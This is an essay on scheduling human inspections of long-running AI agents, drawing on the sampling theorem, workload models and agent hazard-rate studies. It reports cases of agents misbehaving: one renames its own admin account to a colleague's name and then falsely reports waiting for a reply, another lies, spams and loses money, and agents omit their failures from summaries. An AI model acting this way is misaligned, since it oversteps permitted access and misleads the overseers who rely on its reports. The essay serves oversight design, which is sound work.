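# How often a human should inspect a long-running AI agent

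## What an inspection schedule has to decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. It uses the result of each action in choosing the next. A long-running agent repeats this cycle for hours or days on a single assignment, while the person who gave the assignment does other work. An inspection schedule is that person's rule for deciding when to come back and what to check. The person needs a schedule because agents produce text faster than people can read it. Nobody reads the whole record of a long run, but someone who reads none of it will discover mistakes only through the damage they cause.

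### How long agents run unattended

Several companies reported agent runs of a day or longer in 2026. In January Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a swarm of agents at the coding company Cursor had built a web browser in a week. Cursor's chief executive said there was no human intervention and wrote that the browser "kind of works". In February *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) described an experiment in which OpenAI's Codex agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. In the longest of these runs, in August, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Staff at Anthropic, which develops Claude, occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Anthropic reports that the agents produced 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. A person reading one line per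 second, day and night, would need five months to read them all. Nobody had to read them because Lean checks proofs mechanically, but most assignments have no such checker.

Everyday use is more modest. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how long Codex was active for each user on June 11, 2026. Among OpenAI employees who used it that day, the median was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible only because these people ran several agents at once. Both figures add up all of a person's runs, so they don't show how long a single run lasted. Users outside OpenAI had much lower totals. But the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those human hours, and the agent itself may need far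 less time. An unattended run of eight hours is therefore long for ordinary use, though short compared with the published demonstrations.

### What the record contains and what a reviewer sees

A run's trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's messages, its tool calls, their results, and the changes it made to files or systems. A step is one action together with its result. A day of work can contain many steps. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that ran a small app company on its own for 24 hours and made 1,129 tool calls, or about 47 an hour.

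A reviewer can read the full log, a summary, or the files that the agent changed. The log is the most complete but the hardest to use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what a person has to follow in it: reasoning traces, tool choices, the arguments passed to each tool, and plans and their revisions, all arriving faster than anyone can review them. A summary is short, but the agent usually writes it, and agents sometimes leave out their own failures. Changed files are solid evidence of their own contents, but not of anything the agent did elsewhere.

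*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a released trajectory that shows how much it matters what an inspector looks at. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, and for the last 81 turns the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. An inspector who checked only the files would have found the repository missing without learning why, and one who read only the status messages would have concluded that Alex was slow to answer. The log alone recorded the renaming and the misdirected message, which were the only two actions that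 had changed anything outside the agent.

### Approving, inspecting, interrupting, reviewing

People use "human oversight" for several different acts. Approval is consent to a step before the agent carries it out, and the agent waits for the answer. Inspection means reading part of the trajectory during the run and judging whether the work is still acceptable; the agent can keep working meanwhile. Interruption stops or redirects the agent. It changes what happens next, but it gives the person no information and does not undo earlier actions. Final review looks at the finished product.

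At a checkpoint, the agent stops at a point fixed in the plan, and a person inspects the work so far and then approves continuing. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other human input. The narrower sense is more useful for scheduling, because inspecting and approving three hours of work takes much longer than allowing one command.

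Requiring approval before an agent acts can prevent harm, but users who face one prompt after another stop attending to what they approve, a problem Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue". Final review takes the least attention, but it happens only after the work is finished. Cursor reports that one run ended with a proposed code change of ten thousand lines, which its staff ran against a large test suite. Such tests can miss faults they weren't written to find. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to judge the work while it is going on.

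Inspecting an agent during a run is worthwhile only if the trajectory shows evidence of errors before the run ends. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Claude annotated the runs, with no human check on its consistency, and most were question-answering exercises that no person was watching. These findings concern what a reader could have found. The same annotation estimated that human review would have reached the fault in only 31 of the 95 runs, compared with 70 for an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored. Both numbers are judgements based on old logs, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

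### The example run

We can compare schedules on the same numbers by using an invented case, in which an agent spends a working day moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. All the values below are also invented.

| Quantity | Value in the example run |
|---|---|
| Length | 8 hours, 480 steps (one a minute) |
| Hazard rate, λ: chance per hour of a first serious error, if none has occurred yet | 0.1 |
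| Cost of one inspection | 5 reviewer-minutes |
| Loss while an error goes unnoticed | 60 reviewer-minutes per hour |

The loss represents the work that someone will have to recheck or redo. It is measured in reviewer-minutes so that it can be compared directly with the time an inspection takes.

Working with these numbers takes three ideas from probability, the first of which is independence. Two events are independent if knowing that one happened doesn't change the chance of the other, and the chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. At 60 steps per hour, a rate of 0.1 serious errors per hour gives each step about a 1 in 600 chance of going seriously wrong. If the steps are independent, all 480 go well with probability (599/600)^480, or about 0.45, so the run has about a 55% chance of containing at least one serious error. Independence is often a poor assumption for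 reviewers. If two readings were independent, a reviewer who notices an error seven times out of ten would miss it both times with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But a reviewer who missed it because they don't know enough about databases will probably miss it again.

The exponential distribution describes the same situation in continuous time. The chance of no error by time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. For eight hours this is e^(−0.8), again 0.45, and the average wait for a first error is 1/λ, or ten hours. The distribution is memoryless, so after five hours without an error, the chance of one in the next hour is 9.5%, the same as in the first hour. Real agents may well behave differently, so the constant rate is only a starting point.

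Suppose a reviewer inspects an eight-hour run only once, at the end, and catches any error. An error in the first hour (probability 9.5%) will have gone unnoticed for about seven and a half hours, and an error in the last hour (4.7%) for about half an hour. Averaging over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities and with error-free runs counted as zero, gives an expected 2.5 hours of unnoticed error. That is a loss of about 150 reviewer-minutes, while an inspection takes 5.

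### When to look, how much to read, which steps must wait

An inspection schedule has to specify when a person inspects the agent, how much of the trajectory they read each time, and which steps need a person's approval before the agent takes them. Each of these can be changed independently, and each affects the outcome.

The timing of inspections affects how much work an error ruins. Two reviewers of the example run might each read 96 of the 480 steps and require no approvals, but one reads 24 steps every two hours and the other reads all 96 at the end. After an hour and a half, the agent misreads the format of a date column. Every record it moves from then on contains the error, so each reviewer notices it at the first inspection. The first reviewer's company loses 30 minutes of work, and the second's loses 390.

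How much a reviewer reads matters separately from how often they inspect. Suppose two reviewers both inspect the agent's work every two hours, when 120 new steps have accumulated, and one reads a random 12 of those steps while the other reads a random 60. If the agent entered a customer's address wrongly in one step, the first reviewer has a 10% chance of reading that step and the second has a 50% chance.

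Neither choice prevents the agent from taking a step it should never take. Suppose both reviewers read everything every two hours, and after 50 minutes the agent deletes the old database before the new one is complete. Both reviewers discover the deletion at the two-hour inspection. A reviewer would still have the data only if they had required the agent to get approval before deleting anything.

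The decisions are logically separate, but they all use the reviewer's limited attention. A reviewer who spends five minutes on 120 steps has two and a half seconds for each, so reading more closely means inspecting less often or spending more time overall. People who run several agents have even less time for each one. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI's users had five or more agents working at once at some point in a single week.

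### Three kinds of error

The misread date column is a corrupting error, meaning that it spoils the work built on top of it. The damage grows every hour until the error is fixed, as the loss rate in the example run represents, and the remedy is to inspect often. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced errors of this kind through 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. In a typical failure, then, the agent could no longer repair the error itself by the time anything looked obviously wrong.

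The models in that study date from 2025, and the step counts may have changed since, but the order of events matters more here. At one step a minute, the gap between steps 7 and 12 lasts five minutes, and no practical schedule of human inspections would reliably fall inside it. A later inspection can still save the rest of the run, because "unrecoverable" in the study means only that the agent did not recover, and a person may be able to. But going back to a saved state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it.

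The wrong address is an isolated error. It damages one item, nothing later depends on it, and correcting it takes as long at hour eight as at hour two, as long as someone finds it before the company posts a letter. Inspecting more often therefore gains almost nothing. The share of steps that somebody reads is what matters, and a careful final review may work as well as any inspection during the run. It is hard to tell from studies of failed runs how common such errors are, because both research teams traced the fault that made each run fail, and an isolated error seldom does that.

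The deleted database is an irreversible harm. The damage is done when the agent acts, and a later inspection can only limit what follows. Mitchell and colleagues give unauthorized payments and the exposure of private data as other examples of such harm. There is little evidence on how often it occurs, since in 92 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent touched no shared or outside system. But agents with real accounts can cause such harm. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agent running its app company lied, spammed and lost $447 within a day, and nobody can recall a message once people have read it. The interval between inspections does not matter for steps like these. The reviewer has to decide in advance which steps need approval, and keep the list short enough to read each request properly.

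## Bandwidth: how fast the agent's state changes

Some parts of an agent's work can be measured, such as how much money it has spent or how many records it has failed to convert. A supervisor can decide how often to check these measurements by how fast they change, since those that change slowly need fewer checks. Communications engineers formalized this idea in the first half of the twentieth century, and the human-factors researcher John Senders later applied it to people watching instrument panels.

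### The sampling theorem

Engineers call any quantity that varies over time a signal, and describe it as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. The signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest of those frequencies. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved that readings taken 1/(2W) apart determine the whole signal, including its values between the readings. He explained informally that a signal cannot reach a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency. The result is usually called the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, because Harry Nyquist had earlier pointed out the importance of that interval in telegraphy.

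A single sine wave shows why the rate has to be 2W. Suppose the agent in the example run moves customer records in batches. Rejected records build up while it loads a batch and fall while it repairs them, so the number waiting swings smoothly from 0 to 100 and back every two hours. The bandwidth W is half a cycle per hour, so 2W is one reading per hour. A reviewer who looks at each high and each low reads 100, 0, 100, 0 and can see the cycle. A reviewer who looks every two hours finds the same count each time and would think it constant. One who looks every 90 minutes, starting from the midpoint, reads 50, 0, 50, 100, 50 and would infer a six-hour cycle instead of a two-hour one.

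Even hourly readings can fail if they all fall at the midpoint, because the count is then 50 every time. Modern statements of the theorem therefore require slightly more than 2W readings per unit of time, and a cautious reviewer might inspect every 45 minutes. In the example run, if nothing the reviewer tracks varies faster than one cycle in two hours, they should look about once an hour, which makes eight inspections, or 40 reviewer-minutes, in total.

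A reviewer who also learns how fast the number is changing can look half as often. A count of 50 could be rising or falling, and the rate of change shows which. Shannon noted that a signal's value and rate of change at every other sampling point are enough to determine it, which lowers the requirement from 2W inspections to W. Fogel (1955), in *A note on the sampling theorem*, extended the theorem this way for human operators, who often perceive how fast a display is moving as well as its position. Breinbjerg, in *Bandlimited Periodic Signals Using Signal and Signal Derivative Sampling*, reports the same saving for signals that repeat, and notes that it matters most when moving between sampling points takes a long time.

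A reviewer who has to stop other work to inspect an agent is in a similar position. If the agent's status page shows "50 records waiting, up from 25 ten minutes ago", one visit every two hours or so is enough, and the reviewer's time on the run falls to about 20 minutes. The rate has to be accurate, though. Shannon warned that readings taken close together must be very precise, and a miscount of five records in one of two readings ten minutes apart changes the estimated rate by 30 records an hour.

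### Senders's model of workload

A pilot has many instruments to watch but can look at only one at a time. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a 1966 report for NASA by Senders, Elkind and colleagues, models how much of an observer's time a panel of instruments takes up. In this model, the ideal observer looks at each instrument at a steady rate of 2W, where W is that instrument's bandwidth.

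How long each look lasts depends on how finely the observer has to read the dial. Let A be the typical size of the signal's swings and E the error the observer can tolerate, both as root-mean-square values. Each look then supplies log₂(A/E) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At 2W looks per unit of time, the instrument produces information at a rate of 2W log₂(A/E), which is the same as W log₂(A²/E²). If each bit takes a time K to absorb, and moving the eyes and settling on a dial takes a further fixed time C, the share of the observer's time that one instrument needs is

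2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C).

The sum of these shares is the workload of the whole panel, and a designer can add another instrument as long as the total stays below 1. Senders and colleagues estimated from earlier experiments that the average look takes about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement. An observer can therefore make 2.5 looks per second, and instruments whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 cycles per second keep them fully occupied.

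The same calculation applies to a person reviewing several agents. Suppose each agent resembles the one in the example run, with a bandwidth of half a cycle per hour, and the reviewer needs three bits per inspection to read its main signal to within an eighth of its typical swing. If each bit takes one minute and reorienting takes two, an inspection takes five minutes, and twelve agents fill the reviewer's hour. Halving the permitted error adds one bit per inspection and lowers the maximum to ten agents. Doubling the bandwidth instead lowers it to six. Under these assumptions, a reviewer with too many agents gains more by assigning them work that changes more slowly than by accepting less precise readings.

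Looking more often than 2W doesn't help the ideal observer, because each look then brings less new information but still takes the fixed time C. In practice the limit is lower than twelve agents, because two will sometimes need attention at once and one will have to wait. Senders and colleagues therefore proposed treating attention as a queue. People also don't keep to a steady rhythm. As Eisma (2021) notes in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, Senders himself called the periodic sampler a "simple and unrealistic model of human behaviour". The model is more useful for working out whether a person could keep up than for predicting when they will look.

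### A loop that looks like progress

Taking readings too far apart can make a fast cycle look like a slow one, or like no change at all, which engineers call aliasing. The false wave in the 90-minute readings was a mild case, and an agent stuck in a loop can produce more severe aliasing.

Suppose a fault makes the migration agent repeat the same hour of work. It loads a batch, accumulates rejected records at six a minute, then clears the batch at the end of the hour and starts again. A reviewer who inspects every hour, just after each reset, finds no rejected records each time, so the agent looks healthy. A reviewer who inspects every 50 minutes sees counts of 300, 240, 180, 120, 60 and 0, so the agent appears to be working steadily through its errors, although it has achieved nothing in five hours. Neither reviewer can detect the fault from their own counts, since a healthy run could have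 produced the same numbers.

Agents sometimes get stuck repeating steps that don't work. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which describes an automated research system, lists repeated attempts to install the same failing software component and to change the computing environment without making progress. The system's monitor reads the agent's output continuously, so it can detect the repetition directly.

A pilot who looks away from a dial cannot find out afterwards what it showed, but a human reviewer has the simpler defence of looking back through the trajectory, which keeps every reading. A chart of rejected records since the last inspection would show the hourly rise and reset. Aliasing is therefore mainly a danger for reviewers who check only the agent's current status. Inspecting at irregular times also helps, because the inspections then fall at different points in the loop.

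### Choosing a signal and estimating its bandwidth

An agent has no instrument panel, so the supervisor has to decide what to measure. Each of the obvious candidates leaves something out.

| Signal | Possible reading in the example run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passing | Share of trial queries that give the same answer in both databases | Faults that no test covers |
| Spending | Dollars per hour on computing and model use | Cheap mistakes |
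| Distance from the plan | Recent steps that match no item in the migration plan | A bad plan that the agent follows exactly |
| Scope of files touched | Tables and files changed outside the customer records | Damage to the customer records themselves |

Spending appears as a rate because total spending never falls, so a rise in the total is little evidence that anything has changed. Distance from the plan is the hardest of the four to quantify. One approach, described in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), is to convert a coding agent's trajectory into a graph of its actions and a sequence of problem-solving phases, then use fixed algorithms to check both for drift.

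Once the supervisor has chosen a signal, they can estimate its bandwidth from the logs of earlier runs. Data centres offer a good precedent, because their operators also have to decide how often to take measurements. *Towards a Cost vs. Quality Sweet Spot for Monitoring Networks* (Yaseen, Arzani and colleagues, 2021) examined the monitoring systems of a large cloud provider and found that administrators had mostly chosen measurement rates by default or by intuition, and often could not say whether a rate was adequate.

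The researchers applied a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its component waves and gives the energy of each, to the record of each measurement. Starting from the slowest wave, they added up the energies until they reached 99% of the total. They estimated the necessary sampling rate as twice the frequency at that point. They left out the last 1% because it was often just measurement noise. If reaching 99% took every frequency in the record, they assumed the record was too sparse to show the true bandwidth.

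The study covered 1,613 pairs of a metric and a device, with 14 metrics such as temperature, memory use and dropped data. Operators measured more often than necessary in 89% of the pairs, and in about a fifth of the cases they could have measured roughly a thousand times less often. In about 11%, they seemed to measure too rarely, though noise or missing data may explain some of those. The necessary rate for temperature ranged from about one reading every two weeks on one device to one every five and a half minutes on another. It also changed over time on the same device.

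Yaseen and colleagues suggest detecting aliasing by measuring at two rates, one of which is not a whole multiple of the other, and comparing the component waves. If the signal contains waves too fast for the slower rate, the two sets of results disagree. The two reviewers of the looping agent had unknowingly set up such a test, with one inspecting every 60 minutes and the other every 50. They would have discovered the problem by comparing their findings.

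The same procedure would work on the example run's log, which contains 480 readings, one a minute. A supervisor should first subtract the average, since a large average would otherwise account for nearly all the energy and make any signal look constant. An eight-hour run contains only four cycles of a two-hour wave, which is too few for a precise answer, so logs from several similar runs would be better.

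The 99% cut-off is a bigger problem for agents than for data centres, because with agents a single event may be the one that matters most. Suppose the count of rejected records rises 50 above and falls 50 below its average every two hours, as usual, and once during the run it jumps by 50 for a single minute. The jump contributes about 0.4% of the signal's energy, so the procedure ignores it and still recommends hourly readings. Yaseen and colleagues accept that a first-of-its-kind event may be the hardest case for their method, but reply that in data centres the most critical problems are those that recur.

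Bandwidth can also be measured per step or per hour. In the example run, one cycle in two hours is one cycle in 120 steps. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, timed a small, fast model on real debugging work and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. An agent at that pace would finish 120 steps in about three minutes, so hourly inspections would miss almost everything. Modgil also replayed 20 recorded trajectories through a monitor whose alarm level faded with clock time. With one second between actions, every trajectory set off the alarm and kept it on, but with 60 seconds, only one reached the alarm level. A monitor that counted actions instead of seconds gave identical results at every speed. So for signals that depend on the agent's own work, it is safer to estimate bandwidth per step and convert it to hours once the agent's pace is known.

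An average over past runs can still be wrong for the run in progress. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one model inspect a coding agent at fixed intervals and give it advice each time, on 300 software bugs. The agent had failed to fix 155 of them without help. It fixed 24% of these when inspected every 3 steps, but only 14% when inspected every 15. Of the 145 bugs it had fixed alone, it fixed at least 88% whatever the interval. The struggling runs may have benefited as much from more frequent advice as from closer watching, but an interval chosen for the typical run would have suited neither group well.

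### Following a number and checking a limit

The theorem gives the rate needed to reconstruct a signal, which means knowing its value at every moment. Few supervisors want that much detail; the person responsible for the migration doesn't care whether the agent has rejected 40 records or 60, as long as the number stays reasonable. Senders and colleagues say that most real observers are instead "check-reading", which means deciding only whether a value is above, below or within acceptable limits.

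For check-reading, the distance to the limit matters as well as the bandwidth. The data-processing system in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) warns when an agent has dropped 30% of the rows in a table. If the share of dropped rows varies equally fast in two runs, but between 1% and 3% in one and between 26% and 28% in the other, both runs have the same bandwidth. The theorem therefore gives the same interval for both, but a sensible supervisor would leave the first alone for much longer. Senders and colleagues suggest looking again when the chance of crossing the limit has risen above an acceptable level, so the time of the next look depends on the last reading.

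This weakens one piece of evidence for the periodic model. In Senders's earlier experiments, people looked at dials roughly in proportion to their bandwidths, as the model predicts. But those people were checking the dials against limits, and the 1966 report explains that the proportions matched the prediction only because every dial had the same limits and the same size of swings.

The accuracy a supervisor needs also affects which fluctuations matter. Senders and colleagues describe a signal with large, slow swings and a small, fast ripple on top. The observer only needs to look often enough to follow the slow swings, unless the signal is so close to the limit that the ripple could carry it across. Then the observer has to follow the ripple too. An agent's spending might drift over hours and also fluctuate from minute to minute with individual purchases, but the short-term fluctuations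 matter only when the budget is nearly gone.

Reconstruction also comes too late to be much use in stopping an agent, because Shannon's formula for the value between two readings uses readings from both before and after. At two o'clock a reviewer may be able to work out that the count of rejected records crossed a limit at ten past one, but in the example run that 50-minute delay adds 50 reviewer-minutes of rework. The theorem does not account for this rework or for the five minutes a reviewer spends on each inspection.

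A human may not need to read the signals that fit the theorem best. The data-processing system checks its numbers after every execution with fixed rules, which need no language model and cost almost nothing to run. Its developers tuned those rules on 30 tasks, so the limits may not suit other work, but any supervisor with a numerical log can do something similar. A program can check the numbers at every step and call a person when one approaches its limit. The person can then focus on inspecting things that are hard to measure, such as whether the plan still makes sense. Bandwidth is only a loose guide for those inspections, because computing a Fourier transform requires numerical data. Yaseen and colleagues restricted their study to numerical measurements and left events and text to later research.

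The analogy fails completely for a single destructive step. If the agent deletes the old database, a graph of its record count is flat and then drops vertically to zero. Building a vertical drop out of sine waves requires arbitrarily high frequencies, so the signal has no finite bandwidth and no inspection rate is high enough. In his informal explanation, Shannon assumed that a signal takes half a cycle to reach a new value, but an agent with permission to delete can empty the database with one command.

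The misreading of the date column also begins suddenly, and it may not affect any of the signals in the table. The agent keeps loading records at the usual speed and cost, as planned, and the tests pass unless one of them checks dates. Measuring how fast the agent's state normally changes gives no warning of such an error, but a supervisor can estimate how often such errors begin.

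## Hazard: how long before something goes wrong

Errors like the misread date column begin without warning, but perhaps at a fairly steady average rate, called the hazard rate λ. A supervisor who knows λ can calculate the chance that a run has gone wrong since the last inspection, but can't predict when a particular run will go wrong.

### From a rate to an interval

Let S(t) be the chance that a run is still free of serious errors at time t. In a short period Δ, a share λΔ of the error-free runs goes wrong, so S(t + Δ) = S(t) × (1 − λΔ). As Δ shrinks towards zero, this becomes dS/dt = −λS. If λ is constant, the solution is S(t) = e^(−λt), the exponential formula already applied to the example run. If λ changes over time, the total hazard accumulated from 0 to t replaces λt in the formula.

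The half-life, the time at which S(t) falls to one half, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. In the example run it is 6.9 hours. An agent that takes n independent steps an hour gets each one right with probability e^(−λ/n). The table converts between these measures for an agent that takes one step a minute.

| Success per step | Hazard rate per hour | Half-life | Chance of eight clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|
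| 99% | 0.60 | 1.1 hours | 0.8% |
| 99.83% (example run) | 0.10 | 6.9 hours | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 11.6 hours | 62% |
| 99.99% | 0.006 | 116 hours | 95% |

A supervisor can also set a limit, c, on the chance that an error begins between two inspections. The longest interval that respects the limit is −ln(1 − c)/λ. In the example run, a limit of 1% gives an interval of 0.01005/0.1 hours, or six minutes. The supervisor would have to inspect 80 times in eight hours and, at five minutes per inspection, would spend 400 of the 480 minutes inspecting. A limit of 5% allows 31 minutes between inspections, and 10% allows 63.

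A stricter limit on the risk per interval doesn't reduce the number of errors the agent makes. The chance of getting through 80 intervals without an error, at a 1% risk in each, is 0.99^80, which is again about 45%. More frequent inspections only shorten the time an error goes unnoticed, so the right limit depends on how the harm done in that time compares with the value of the reviewer's time.

### Ord's half-life

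Much of the evidence on agents' hazard rates comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to that time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

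Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation. If a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, then the chance of success declines exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

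The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For the example run, the 99% horizon is six minutes, the same interval as before. Ord compared exponential curves with METR's for six agents and judged that the two fitted about equally well overall, though the exponential curves have one fewer parameter. He did not test this formally, and he limited the claim to METR's tasks.

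A constant hazard fits some of the data poorly. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks AI models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. A constant hazard predicts about three times shorter. Human results deviated further. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

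By 2026 Ord had changed his mind, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as saying that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao also cites Hamilton, who fitted the survival curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and declines over time if κ is lower. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

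A declining hazard does not prove that agents become safer as they work, because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of a company's databases are tidy, with a constant hazard of 0.02 per hour, and half are messy, with a constant hazard of 0.5. In the first hour, 21% of all runs go wrong. Of the runs that are still clean after seven hours, only 3% go wrong in the eighth, because nearly all of them involve tidy databases. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves that such a mix of tasks can explain every curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Such a curve could arise even if the hazard rose during each task.

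Tasks do seem to vary this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an agent based on GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, the agent succeeded on every run of about a third of them, failed on every run of another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had an even chance of success on every run, only one task in 32 would give six identical results.

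Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the chance of one success on a task twice as long. This is true for any λ, so it still holds when tasks with different hazards are averaged. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's records. For a typical leading model, two successes were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. The result was statistically clear for nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on. The claim that the hazard falls during a task therefore lacks support, and the evidence that it rises is fragile.

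The mixture still matters to a supervisor who doesn't know whether the database is tidy. A run that has gone several hours without an error probably involves a tidy database, so the supervisor can expect fewer errors from then on. But they have to inspect the run to know that it has had no errors.

### What the 2026 estimates imply

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the hazard is constant, that means about 0.06 failures per hour of human work, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.13. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

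Errors in the human times carry over to the hazard. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

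Extrapolating from 50% success to 99% adds another uncertainty. For a 12-hour 50% horizon, Ord's rule gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The constant hazard per human minute that Ord's rule assumes can't describe that range, which includes the ten-minute estimate.

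Companies' records of their own work suggest much higher hazards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The mix of tasks also changed, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

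Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's data with an estimate that extends METR's measurements to newer models using their scores on other benchmarks. For September, that estimate gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI. The table converts all these results to hazards, using the middle of each range of task lengths.

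| Measurement | Result | Implied hazard per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend extended to September 2026 | 80% success at 26.7 hours | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks | 50% success at 12 hours | 0.06 |
| OpenAI's tasks of 4–8 hours, October | 35% success | 0.17 |
| OpenAI's tasks of 2–4 hours, October | 46% success | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's 80% horizon | 80% success at 12 minutes | 1.1 |

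If the chance of an error between inspections is limited to 1%, an agent can do 72 minutes of human work before the next inspection at the lowest of these hazards and about half a minute at the highest. Naam concludes that the benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap may instead arise because researchers sometimes delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible. If 15% of tasks failed regardless of length and the hazard were otherwise constant, the 80% horizon would be only about a quarter as long as it would be without those failures. Such failures would also help explain why the OpenAI hazards in the table fall as tasks get longer.

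The hazard also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the hazard was about six times as high for the coding. The supervisor's own records of similar runs are therefore a better guide than a published average, although a short record with no errors gives only an upper bound on λ.

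### Human hours and hours on the clock

A time horizon measures how much work a task contains. METR warns that it does not measure how long an agent can work on its own, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. To convert a hazard per hour of human work to a hazard per clock hour, the supervisor multiplies it by the agent's speed, which is the number of hours of human work the agent completes in one clock hour.

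Suppose the database migration would take a person 32 hours and takes the agent eight, so the agent's speed is 4. An agent with a 12-hour horizon then has a hazard of 0.058 × 4, or 0.23 per clock hour, and a half-life of three clock hours. Its chance of completing the migration is 16%. A supervisor who mistook the horizon for 12 clock hours would expect 63%. The example run's hazard of 0.1 per clock hour converts to 0.025 per human hour. That gives a horizon of about 28 hours, which is longer than METR can measure reliably.

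The speed isn't constant either. An agent that waits an hour for a large file to copy does almost no work and probably makes few errors. A supervisor can allow for this by estimating how long a human would need for each phase separately. The estimates should assume a capable newcomer, because the people METR timed had little background knowledge of the projects. An employee who knows the database well might need only 16 hours for the migration, and using that figure would halve the estimated hazard.

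METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole. A hazard calculated from its horizons is therefore probably too low for most office work, even after the conversion.

### How the hazard changes during a run

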